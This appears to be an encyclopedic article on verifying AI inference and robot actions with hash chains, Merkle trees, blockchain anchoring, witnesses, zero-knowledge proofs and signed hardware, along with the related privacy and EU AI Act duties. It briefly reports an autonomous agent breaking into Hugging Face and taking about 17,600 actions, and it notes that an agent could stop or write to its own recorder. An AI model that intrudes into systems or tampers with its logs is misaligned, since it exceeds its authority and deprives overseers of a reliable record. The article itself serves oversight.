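# Blockchain-based verification of AI computations and robot actions

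## What a blockchain is and what it means to check a computation

Blockchain-based verification of AI computations and robot actions is a set of techniques for giving outsiders evidence of what an AI system or a robot did. The operator publishes short fingerprints of the system's inputs, outputs and actions on a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Many designs add evidence that a particular model performed a particular computation. The techniques and their vocabulary come mostly from cryptography and cryptocurrency engineering.

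The running example is a delivery robot that carries parcels across a town for a small company. A model uses camera images and a map to choose a route, and the robot drives the route and writes an entry in a log. The customer, the company's insurer and the city may all later want to know what happened on a trip they didn't see.

### The building blocks

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. If the company changes 14:05 to 14:50 in yesterday's log, the log's hash will no longer match the one the insurer copied down last night.

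A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key. The holder computes the signature with that key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The robot signs each log entry with a private key stored on board, so an entry from another machine fails the check unless someone has copied the robot's key.

A commitment is a published value that fixes data in advance without revealing it. If the company publishes a hash of its route-planning model in March, it cannot pass off a different model as the March one in June. A hash alone does not hide data that an outsider could guess. For example, anyone could hash every street address in town and look for a match. The company therefore mixes a random number into such data before hashing it.

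A Merkle tree commits to many records with a single hash, called the root. To build the tree, the company hashes each record, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only the root remains. To prove that a record is in the tree, it provides the record and the neighbouring hash at each level below the root, which is ten hashes for a day with 1,024 log entries. This lets the company show a customer the entry for her parcel without showing her anyone else's.

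*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US standards agency NIST, traces the idea of a blockchain to 1991, when a signed chain of information served as a ledger for digitally signed documents and made later changes to them easy to show. Bitcoin applied the idea to money in 2008. Users send signed messages called transactions, and the computers that maintain the ledger gather these into blocks. Each block contains the hash of the block before it, so altering an old transaction changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the value in the next block. A forger could recompute all the later hashes on one machine, but many other machines hold copies and would reject the new version. If the company posts the Merkle root of its log to a blockchain every midnight, a practice known as anchoring, it cannot swap in a different root a week later.

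*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from a university research initiative on cryptocurrencies, describes a blockchain as a public bulletin board that people can only add to. The board is useful because every viewer sees the same finalised record and every valid message eventually appears on it, even if some of the computers maintaining the board try to block the message.

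Both properties depend on consensus, the fixed procedure by which the computers agree on the next block. If one computer proposes a block that contains the robot company's root and another proposes a block without it, the procedure determines which block every copy keeps, and the root may have to wait for a later block. Under proof of work, computers compete to solve hashing puzzles for a reward. Under proof of stake, they deposit money and lose some of it if they cheat. Yaga and colleagues note that some ledgers admit only chosen members and that a central body may run them. If three subsidiaries of the robot company maintained the ledger, the insurer would have little reason to trust it.

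A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and executed identically by all the computers that maintain it. A smart contract could hold the customer's payment and release it to the company once a message with the customer's signature arrives. Most of the examples here use the Ethereum blockchain, whose documentation describes execution in *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)* as Y(S, T) = S′. Given the old state S (all accounts, balances and stored data) and a batch of valid transactions T, every computer must arrive at the same new state S′. If one computer reports a different result, the others can detect it because they have done the same calculation.

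### Why a smart contract cannot run a large model

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. A language model first cuts text into tokens, pieces of a few characters each, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is a table of weights, b is a list of additional weights, and f is a non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The product Wx is a matrix multiplication. Without f, any stack of layers would reduce to a single Wx + b and could represent only very simple relationships. The last layer outputs scores, one for each candidate route for a robot or one for each possible next token for a language model. A language model repeats the whole computation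 for every token it writes. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed during inference, when the finished model is run. Almost all the work in inference consists of multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results to running totals.

On a blockchain, every maintaining computer would have to repeat each of those steps. Ethereum measures work in units called gas, which the sender pays for and the network rations. One multiply-and-add step uses 124 gas, 100 of it to read the weight from storage, according to *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025). Ethereum caps a single transaction at 16,777,216 gas, the limit proposed in *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024), so one transaction has room for about 135,000 steps. A whole block could hold 60 million gas in February 2026, according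 to the Ethereum Foundation's *protocol priorities update 2026* (2026). *Agatha* (2021) estimates that a single run of VGG16, an image-recognition network that is small by present standards, would take about 90 billion gas, or 1,500 full blocks at that limit. A language model with 8 billion weights uses nearly all of them for each token, so one token would take about a trillion gas, or some 16,500 blocks. Ethereum's developers plan to try a limit of 200 million gas on a test network in December 2026, which would reduce these block counts by a factor of just over three.

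Very small models can run inside a contract. In *Generation of Optimized Solidity Code for Machine Learning Models using LLMs* (2025), a network that recognises digits in images did so, and uploading its weights to Ethereum's main network was estimated to cost $737. Classifying an image then cost no gas because a read-only request runs on one computer instead of all of them, but this gives up the replication that was the reason for using a blockchain.

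Designers therefore run the model off-chain and put only commitments, results and some means of checking them on the ledger. Allen and colleagues use the contract as an arbitrator. The parties specify in the contract, in advance, the model and data source they will use, and they deposit money. One of them later submits a result, which the contract has to validate even though it cannot compute the result itself. A party that submits a wrong result loses its deposit. In *An Approach to Computable Contracts with Verifiable Computation Outsourcing and Blockchain Transactions*, Brunetta, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) outsource the checking as well but keep the agreement itself on the chain as transactions.

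### Three claims about one delivery

Suppose the robot's log contains three entries: the robot took a camera image and received a destination at 14:05, its model chose the route along Mill Street, and the robot handed over the parcel at 14:31. An outsider who accepts the log accepts three different claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

One claim is that nobody altered the log. The insurer can check this with hashes, by recomputing the Merkle root from the company's files and comparing it with the root recorded on the ledger on Tuesday night. If the two match, the entries are the ones the company committed to that night, though they may have been false when the company wrote them.

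Another claim is that this model produced this route from this input. If M is the model the company committed to in March, x the recorded image and destination, and y the recorded route, the claim is that y = M(x). Allen and colleagues call this computational integrity. An unaltered log is almost no evidence for it, since anyone can write "model M, input x, route y" without running anything. If the company switched on Tuesday to a model that uses less battery, the log would still pass the insurer's check, and the route could be one that M would never have picked. Evidence for this claim has to come from the computation itself. Someone can run M on x again, the company can supply a cryptographic proof, or the chip that ran the model can sign a statement about what it ran.

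The customer cares most about whether the parcel arrived, and checking the log or the model cannot establish that. Her signature, a photograph of the doorstep or a reading from a weight sensor in the robot's hold would help. The company can post any of this evidence to a ledger to protect it from later changes, but the evidence is only as reliable as the person or sensor that produced it. Blockchain engineers use the word oracle for a service that brings outside facts to a smart contract. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can ensure that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Similarly, a doorstep camera may report a delivery when the box is empty.

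The recorded input x has the same weakness. If mud covers the lens, M may correctly compute a poor route, and if someone feeds the robot an old image, y = M(x) still holds. Allen and colleagues treat this as a matter of data integrity, separate from the integrity of the computation. Their example is a self-driving car that has to stop at stop signs. Its owner may doubt the program, its sensor readings, or the link between those readings and the resulting command.

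People confuse these claims often enough that Allen and colleagues list, among common misconceptions, the belief that recording a model's training data and outputs on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. A ledger entry does not prove that the model ran as stated. Even an entry that came with such a proof would not show that the model was any good, since a hash of the weights identifies a model but does not show how it behaves. Allen and colleagues do think the record alone is useful when an organisation releases a model openly, because the organisation can publish the model's hash and users can then check that they have downloaded the genuine file.

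### Who wants the evidence

Paying users have the clearest reason to want a computation checked. A company that sells access to a named model can run something cheaper under the same name. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the ways: using a smaller model at busy times, using less precise numbers than advertised (quantisation), skipping layers, shortening the conversation history, reducing the budget for reasoning, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. All of these save the company money, and a customer who sees only the text cannot detect them if they happen rarely enough. The paper's proposed remedy covers the provider's computation but explicitly excludes whether what external tools report to the model is true, so the parcel problem remains.

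Auditors and governments have other reasons, which brought over 100 researchers and engineers to San Francisco on May 17, 2026, for a workshop on assurance and verification of AI development. Two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, hosted it alongside a large computer security conference. According to the hosts' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running received considerable attention. An outside evaluator who has tested a model needs to know that the public is using that same model, because the test results no longer hold if it has been modified. The same proof would help developers by exposing an insider who tampered with a deployed model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would tie each output to a specific set of weights. Verification would also matter to governments if developers or countries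 agreed to slow down risky work together. Each party would want evidence that the others were keeping to the agreement, without having to hand over its own weights. According to the event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), regulators and insurers may also come to require such assurance.

The workshop is good evidence that researchers take the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that anyone will pay for solutions, because the organisers were also offering grants for the work. The event page lists tamper-resistant logging, proofs and secure hardware among its subjects, but does not mention shared ledgers. It does not list robots either, though their owners have a clear interest in the problem. After a lost parcel or a collision with a cyclist, an owner has to show people who have good reason to doubt the owner's own files which software was controlling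 the robot and what its sensors had detected.

### Whom each method asks one to trust

Blockchains still require trust. The NIST report's lead author, Dylan Yaga, so often met the opposite belief that he addressed it in Machine Design's *NIST Report Explains Blockchain*: "You do need trust," he said, "Just not a trusted third party, like a bank." Each way of checking an AI system also requires trust. A signed log comes from the very party under suspicion, as Song observes of signed receipts. Only someone with the weights and the input can run the model again, which rules out customers of a company that keeps its weights secret. Secure hardware requires trusting the chip's maker and whoever can physically reach the machine.

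Someone who relies on a cryptographic proof doesn't have to trust any person's honesty, only the mathematics and the software that implements it, but the mathematics can fail too. In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026) warned that BN254, an elliptic curve that many proof systems on Ethereum and other networks depend on, should now be considered insecure even against ordinary computers. Ethereum's base layer was not at risk.

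The grouping below roughly follows *EigenAI* (2026), a developer's paper on checking inference, but adds logging. None of the four methods alone can show that the parcel arrived.

| Method | What happens | What it supports | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The operator signs records and posts their hash to a ledger | Nobody altered the record since | The operator, for true and complete entries; enough of the ledger's maintainers |
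| Cryptographic proof | The operator attaches a proof, often a zero-knowledge proof that keeps the weights secret | The committed model gave this output for this input | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Re-execution | Others run the model again and compare, in some designs with deposits at stake | The same | At least one honest checker who has the model and the input |
| Signing hardware | A protected area of a chip runs the model and signs a statement of what it ran (attestation) | The same | The chip's maker, its keys and firmware; whoever has physical access |

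## Keeping a record of AI activity that cannot be quietly altered

Logging is the cheapest of the four methods, and the other three rely on it. A proof that model M chose the route along Mill Street is of little use to the insurer if the company can later swap the recorded route for another. An ordinary log file doesn't prevent this, because anyone with administrator access can edit it. They can also edit a tamper-evident log, but an outsider can detect the change if someone other than the operator has kept a few of the log's hashes.

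### From one event to a root on a ledger

When a robot hands over a parcel, its software writes a record. A useful record contains a sequence number, the time, the robot's identifier, the action, a hash of the input, a hash of the model that chose the action, and the version of the record format. The input itself, here a camera image, stays in the company's ordinary storage.

Without a format version, a change in the record format can look like tampering. The documentation of *waxseal*, an open-source logging library, describes a production system whose engineers added fields to the hashed data without marking the change. Every older record then failed verification.

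The robot signs the record with its private key. The software then links the records as a blockchain links its blocks, by hashing each signed record together with the previous hash. The result is a hash chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is signed record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

Several small open-source tools keep such records for AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as searching a database or sending an email. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes one that Brian Kuan wrote in about 5,300 lines of Python. It runs inside the agent and writes a line for each tool call, model call, data access and approval. It hashes the raw values and keeps a summary. It removes secrets and personal data from the summary by matching common patterns, so it could miss a secret in an unusual format. Another tool, *arcaeon-ledger*,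 can also record what the agent had permission to do.

A chain is an awkward way to show someone a single record, because connecting record 500 to the day's last hash requires every record in between. The company therefore also builds a Merkle tree at midnight. If its fleet wrote a million records that day, 20 levels are enough, because each level halves the number of hashes and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The proof that one record belongs to the tree consists of 20 neighbouring hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. Doubling the number of records would add one more hash to the proof. Only the root goes on the ledger, and it stays at 32 bytes however large the log grows.

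Months later, the insurer wants to check the entry for 14:31. The company sends the signed record, any random number it mixed in, and the 20 hashes. The insurer then takes four steps:

1. Check the signature with the robot's public key.
2. Hash the record.
3. Join the result to the first neighbouring hash and hash the pair, then repeat with the other 19.
4. Read that day's root from the ledger and compare it with the result.

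If the two differ, the record was not in that day's tree. To check the whole log, the insurer must recompute the chain and the tree from all the records.

Posting the root on Ethereum takes roughly 45,000 gas, less than a thousandth of a 60-million-gas block. An ordinary transaction uses 21,000 gas, storing a new 32-byte value in a contract uses about 22,000 more, and the rest is overhead. The fee is the amount of gas multiplied by the price of gas in ether, Ethereum's currency, and both that price and the value of ether change constantly. At illustrative prices of a billionth of an ether per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether, the fee is about 13.5 cents. Posting the million records one at a time would cost about $135,000 at those prices and fill 750 blocks.

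The company also has to wait for a transaction to become definitive. Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds and normally finalises a block after about a quarter of an hour. Bitcoin aims for one block every ten minutes, and cautious users wait for six blocks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains why in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). When two valid blocks compete, the network usually keeps the longer chain, so a transaction counts as definitive only when a few more blocks have followed it.

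### What a matching root leaves open

A match shows that the record existed by the time the network added the block, but not how much earlier the company wrote it. The company could write an entry at 23:50, give it the time 14:31, and still include it in the midnight tree. Putting the hash of a recent block into each entry would set an earliest possible time, because nobody can know that hash before the block exists. An entry with the hash of a block from 14:30 was written no earlier than 14:30, though it could have been written later.

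A match also cannot reveal events that the software never recorded. If the robot drops the parcel into a canal and writes no entry, the log has no gap for anyone to find. An operator who holds the only copy can delete an entry afterwards almost as easily, by removing it, recomputing every later hash and signing everything again, which leaves a consistent file. The same recomputation hides edits, so Zorz is too generous in saying that a chain the operator keeps to itself at least proves that nobody altered or reordered the records. The promise on the project's own page, *halo-record*, that any party can verify the log "without trusting whoever produced it" holds only if someone else has stored a hash from the log.

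That someone is called a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. A blockchain can serve the same purpose. According to the notes for *arcaeon-ledger*, security depends on the longest gap between deposits, not the average gap. If the company normally deposits a hash every hour but its connection fails from 13:00 to 19:00, it can rewrite that afternoon's records before the next deposit. A dishonest company could cause such a failure deliberately. More frequent deposits shorten the window but cost more. At the illustrative prices above, depositing a root every minute would cost about $194 a day.

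Events that involve a second party are easier to protect. If the robot sends a signed receipt to the customer's phone at the handover and the midnight tree doesn't contain that entry, the customer can prove the omission. But nobody holds a receipt when the robot scrapes a parked car at night. The software could write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that an hour without entries would stand out, but this only helps while the software is running and recording events truthfully.

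Kuan gave Zorz a recent example of an incomplete record. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, the company said that reconstructing those actions by hand was impractical and that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Reading one action a minute without a break would have taken about 12 days. Hash chains could not have recovered the missing logs, but a witness's record count would have shown how many entries were gone.

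Entries may also be false from the start, as when a camera reports a delivery but the box is empty. A thief who copies the robot's key, or an employee who can reach a backup of it, can sign any entry. Public roots limit the damage, since the thief cannot add entries to trees whose roots the company posted before the theft. An agent that gains control of its own process could also stop a recorder running inside that process, so some designers put the recorder in a separate process and route all the agent's traffic through it.

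### Different logs for different readers

Suppose the robot damaged the parcel. The company wants compensation from the robot's manufacturer, so it sends the manufacturer a signed log with the entry "dropped at 14:31". It sends the customer another signed log with the entry "handed over at 14:31". Each log has a valid chain and a valid tree, and neither recipient can find a fault in its copy. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or a split view.

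Publishing the root on a public ledger prevents a company from giving two readers different logs. The two logs have different roots, and only one can match the root on the ledger, so whoever received the other log will notice. This works only if both readers know in advance where to look, since a company that could post two roots for the same day could send each reader to a different one. A smart contract can prevent this by accepting only one root per company per day. The readers must also get the root from the ledger, not from the company's website.

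Even with a single root, the company could put both entries into the same tree, at positions 500 and 501, and show each reader one of them with a valid path. An auditor who reads the whole log would find the contradiction, but a customer who sees only her own entry would not. The company can rule this out by using a tree in which the trip number determines the record's position, because each position holds only one record.

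### Witnesses instead of a blockchain

Web browsers have relied on public logs that don't use a blockchain for over a decade. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate from one of many certificate authorities confirming that the site's key belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency. Authorities now submit certificates to public logs, which are Merkle trees, and receive a signed promise that each certificate will appear within a fixed time. Major browsers reject certificates without such promises. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

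The operator of such a log regularly signs its current root and number of entries. The operator can also provide a consistency proof, a short list of hashes (about 20 for a million entries) that lets anyone confirm that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with the new ones at the end. The original design left readers to compare the roots they had received. Newer transparency logs add witnesses, independent organisations that each remember the last root they saw, check the consistency proof, and sign the new root.

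Requiring more witness signatures makes it harder for an operator to show different logs to different readers, but it also makes the log easier to interrupt. Suppose there are n witnesses and a reader accepts a root only if at least k of them have signed it. Any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting roots, so the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to get both accepted. If readers require three signatures out of five, one dishonest witness is enough. If they require four, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log stops whenever two witnesses are offline.

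| | Log signed by one operator | Transparency log with witnesses | Root on a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits and deletions | The operator can hide them | Readers can detect changes to anything under a witnessed root | Readers can detect changes to anything under a posted root |
| Different logs for different readers | Readers find out only by comparing copies | Requires enough dishonest witnesses | Requires control over the ledger's consensus, if each day has one root |
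| Events never recorded | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| False entries | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Stolen key | The thief can rewrite the past | The thief can add entries but not change old ones | The thief can add entries but not change old ones |
| Cost and delay | Storage only | Someone has to run the witnesses; seconds | A fee for each root; minutes to an hour |

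### The argument over whether anyone needs the blockchain

On these points a blockchain and a good set of witnesses offer nearly the same protection, which supports an old objection to blockchains. In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier (2019) argued that all of the many blockchain applications he had looked at could have been just as secure without a blockchain. He defines a blockchain as a ledger that anyone can read, a consensus procedure that anyone can join, and a currency that rewards people for taking part. He dismisses private blockchains, which restrict who can take part, as a new name for an old idea, an append-only record with a list of people allowed to add to it.

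Schneier mainly argues that a public blockchain moves trust from people and institutions to cryptography, software and networks. When the technology fails, the victim has nobody to appeal to. The people who run a blockchain can still step outside its rules and change them, as Ethereum's community did after a large theft in 2016. Schneier adds that a few companies dominate much of the system in practice. He also doubts that the manipulation of audit data is the major security risk for most organisations.

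Some of these objections have little force against anchoring. Slow transaction processing does not matter to a company that posts 32 bytes a day, and the company does not lose its funds if it loses the key it posts with. The remark about audit data is harder to answer. By Kuan's account, the problems in the Hugging Face case were missing logs and too many actions to read, and nobody reported altered records. AI agents do strengthen the case for tamper evidence in one way, because the software under investigation may be able to write to its own log, but witnesses also protect against that.

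Schneier suggests asking what a system would look like without a blockchain. The robot company could instead use a transparency log, with the insurer, the city and a consumer group as witnesses. Because these witnesses have different interests, they would be unlikely to help the company deceive one another.

O'Reilly's book chapter *Why Build a Blockchain Truth Machine for AI?* proposes recording facts about an AI system on a tamper-evident ledger, including its purpose, training data, known biases and the conditions in which it performs badly, because many parties contribute to a model and any of them could interfere with it. A more recent version of the idea comes from the Advanced AI Society, which promotes what it calls "proof of control". *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the society's leader, Tricia Wang, thinks people cannot supervise trillions of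 actions by AI agents, so machines will have to do it. At present the public has to trust either the AI companies or an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The society wants agents to use distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs to prove that they are authorised to act, and wants to make it impossible for them to falsify their logs.

Roberts reports that Schneier sits on the society's advisory board. This is surprising given his 2019 essay, but it would be a stretch to treat the appointment as a retraction, since Roberts doesn't quote him and the society's programme covers much more than ledgers. Roberts also notes that the society's members include many figures from the blockchain industry, which gives sceptics a reason to see the proposal as self-serving. However, the first version of the society's standard is housed at the Linux Foundation,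 a long-established home for open-source projects.

Wang's question about who does the watching also applies to witnesses. Kuan plans to fund halo-record by running a witness service, so customers who rely on that service would be trusting Kuan instead of the agent's vendor. A public blockchain is better when the parties cannot agree on any set of witnesses, as may happen between rival companies or governments. It is also convenient when a smart contract holds the customer's payment, because the contract can read the root and check a 640-byte proof by itself. Witnesses seem sufficient for a delivery company that an insurer and a city already monitor.

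### Personal data in a log that nobody can erase

A delivery log contains names, addresses and photographs of doorsteps. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase data like this. The company can delete a file from its own storage, but it cannot remove a transaction from every copy of a public blockchain. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply with the GDPR.

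The law still applies if the company posts only hashes. The EDPB considers a hash of personal data to be personal data, even if the company mixes in a secret key or a long random number, known as a salt. As long as the company keeps the record and the salt, it can hash them again and find the match on the ledger, which links the hash to the customer. The EDPB generally regards unsalted hashes, which outsiders can match by guessing, as inadequate protection on a public blockchain.

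Erasure therefore has to happen off the chain, and the method depends on what the company posted. If it posted encrypted data, it can delete the decryption key, but the data will become readable again if someone later breaks the encryption. If it posted a salted hash, it can delete the record and the salt. Nobody should then be able to link the hash to the customer, assuming the salt never leaked and the hash function stays secure.

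The EDPB has the most confidence in commitments that are "perfectly hiding". The standard example, the Pedersen commitment, has the form

C = gᵐhʳ

where m is the record written as a number, r is a random number, and g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. For any other record m′ there is a random number r′ that gives exactly the same C. Once the company deletes m and r, C on its own contains no information about the record, even for someone with unlimited computing power. The weakness is on the other side. Anyone who found the exponent that turns g into h could pass off C as a commitment to a different record, so the protection against tampering still depends on that calculation being infeasible.

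With a Merkle tree, the company can delete one customer's entry and salt but keep the entry's hash, which is all that the proofs for the other entries need from it. The EDPB describes a similar outcome on the ledger itself, where a transaction has lost its meaning but can still be used to verify others. After the deletion, the company can no longer prove that it made that delivery, and an auditor who finds a hash without its entry cannot tell whether the company honoured a customer's request or removed an embarrassing entry. Logging the request, without the customer's details, would help.

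Even so, the EDPB discourages putting personal data on a blockchain, including in hashed or encrypted form. Where this is necessary, the board prefers a keyed hash or a commitment that only proves the data existed. It wants organisations to use a public blockchain only if at least one of their purposes requires public access, and otherwise to favour permissioned ones, in which an authority decides who takes part, because these make it easier to establish who is legally responsible for the data. Permissioned blockchains are close to the private blockchains that Schneier called uninteresting, and that Ahmed Amer, a computer engineer at Santa Clara University, had defended against him in *Why Private Blockchains Are Interesting*.

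The EDPB adopted the final guidelines on July 7, 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes from the April 2025 draft (*EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*). Some consultation respondents had complained that the guidelines "ban public blockchains", a complaint the EDPB (2026) classed among general opinions unrelated to the guidelines' substance. The guidelines contain no ban, but a company that wants to post customers' hashes to Ethereum has to document why it needs to. The board also recommends considering other tools if a blockchain's strong integrity is unnecessary, and for many companies a witnessed log would be one such tool.

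### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

While data protection law limits what companies may keep, the EU's AI Act will require some of them to keep logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. The article does not mention hashes, tamper evidence or blockchains, so an ordinary editable log could satisfy it.

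Developers still use the article to promote tamper-evident tools. The *Arcaeon Ledger* directory page advertises a companion product as "Article-12-in-a-box". Zorz describes halo-record more carefully, saying that it doesn't certify anyone but gives an assessor something to check. The commercial pressure may come instead from insurers and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Kuan told Zorz that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging and that insurers are starting to ask about it, although most of halo-record's early users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

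Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly data protection law, take precedence over both rules. Neither rule justifies keeping a customer's hash on a ledger forever, and the EDPB says a blockchain's lifetime is not automatically a suitable retention period.

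None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already on the market by those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

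The delivery robot will probably come under separate rules, because the amendment moves machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must add matching requirements, including the duty to keep logs, to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2, 2028. These will cover only high-risk AI, and the amendment narrows what counts as a safety component. A model that stops the robot when a cyclist appears could qualify, but one that only looks for the quickest way to Mill Street probably would not.

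## Establishing that recorded inputs are true to their source

Suppose the city limits delivery robots to 6 km/h on pavements, and a worn wheel sensor reports 5 km/h while the robot is travelling at 9 km/h. Once the company has anchored the reading, every later check of the log succeeds, because a ledger stores false readings as permanently as true ones. A cryptographic proof would cover only what the software calculated from the 5 km/h reading. Blockchain engineers call this the oracle problem. A smart contract can act only on data supplied from outside, and it cannot check that data against the world.

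### From the source to the commitment

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, shows exactly where the evidence stops. The paper describes a system in which one AI agent proves to another that a private number satisfies a rule. In the main example, a trading agent wants to place a client's order worth $7.35 million. A risk agent has to know that the order is within a $10 million cap, but not the amount. The trading agent therefore sends a Pedersen commitment to v, the amount in cents: C = gᵛhʳ. If L is the cap, anyone can compute a commitment to the unused part of it:

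gᴸ / C = gᴸ⁻ᵛh⁻ʳ

The trading agent then proves that v and L − v both lie between 0 and 2³². If the order exceeded the cap, L − v would be negative. In modular arithmetic, a negative number wraps round to one far above 2³², so the proof would fail.

Proving that one 32-bit number lies in its range took 6.2 milliseconds on a single virtual processor. Checking the proof took 1.0 millisecond, and the proof filled 608 bytes. The cap requires two ranges, so a complete check is probably somewhat slower, but still fast enough for an agent that is waiting for an answer. The system passed all eleven of its adversarial tests, which included replaying an old proof for a new order and 2,000 random forgery attempts.

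None of those tests covers an agent that commits to the wrong number. If an order is worth $12.5 million and the agent commits to $7.35 million, the proof is still valid because it concerns only the committed number. This is the source-integrity gap. A proof ties a statement to a committed value, but not to the system of record, which is the database or instrument that holds the authoritative value. Gopalakrishna considers this gap, rather than the cost of proofs, the main limit on such systems.

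The paper's preferred remedy is to run the proving software next to the database and have the database sign the commitment. Alternatively, the database can give the agent a signed value, though the agent then sees the value. Gopalakrishna also built a version for protected hardware that signs a statement identifying the program that read the value. So far it has run only with a mock signing authority, which shows that the messages fit together but not that the arrangement is secure. Even with real hardware, the statement would not show what the surrounding machine gave the program, unless the program had its own encrypted connection to the database.

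The gap is wider with a sensor, which has no authoritative database behind it. Akgul, Eplik and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-SenseLM*, describe a system that detects people from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. A model then decides whether to allow entry, refuse it, raise an alarm or abstain. Each decision comes with a zero-knowledge proof that refers to five public values:

- a commitment to features of the signal
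- the hash of a registered model
- the confidence threshold below which the model must abstain
- the time window
- the decision itself

The signal and the weights stay secret. In the paper's tests, the verifier rejected every decision that relied on a lowered threshold, an older model or a proof from an earlier window.

The proof takes the recorded signal as given. Akgul and colleagues assume that the proving software, which runs on the sensing device or a nearby gateway, is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it may try to learn secrets but follows the protocol. They also assume a trusted timestamp. A dishonest device could therefore invent a signal and produce a valid proof, and an honest device could produce one for old radio signals that someone played back nearby. When the researchers mixed in such recordings, the system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by 0.07, and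 it abstained 9.1 percentage points more often. Any protection against replayed signals came from the model abstaining, not from the proof. The paper is also inconsistent about proving time. Its text gives a range from less than a second to a few seconds, but its measurements range from 5 to 19 milliseconds. The slower figure is more plausible for a network with at least 12 million weights.

### Cameras that sign at capture

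A sensor can narrow the gap by signing its readings before other software can change them. This practice is most advanced in cameras. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes an open standard for recording an image's history. The camera or editing program adds a manifest, a set of signed statements about the image's origin, its edits and any use of AI, and ties it cryptographically to the image. A certificate links the signing key to its owner, much as one does for a bank's website. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

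Taking a screenshot removes the manifest, as does uploading the picture to most websites, and C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against removal. A missing manifest is therefore not a sign of forgery, although an insurer could accept only doorstep photographs that have one. A valid manifest shows that nobody has changed the signed statements, but as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, it cannot establish that the scene is true. The manifest may not even show that the picture came from a camera, because a software-only tool on an untrusted device signs whatever pixels it receives and cannot check whether they came from the sensor (*Signing Right Away*, 2025).

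Nikon had a related problem with a dedicated camera. On August 27, 2025, it released firmware that let the Z6 III sign images under the C2PA standard. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode that let him get the camera to sign an image from an uncertified camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he then generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format, grafted it onto a file from a second camera, and used the multiple-exposure mode to obtain a valid signature on an exact digital copy. The camera itself signed the wrong pixels, so Horshack did not have to steal a key or break any cryptography.

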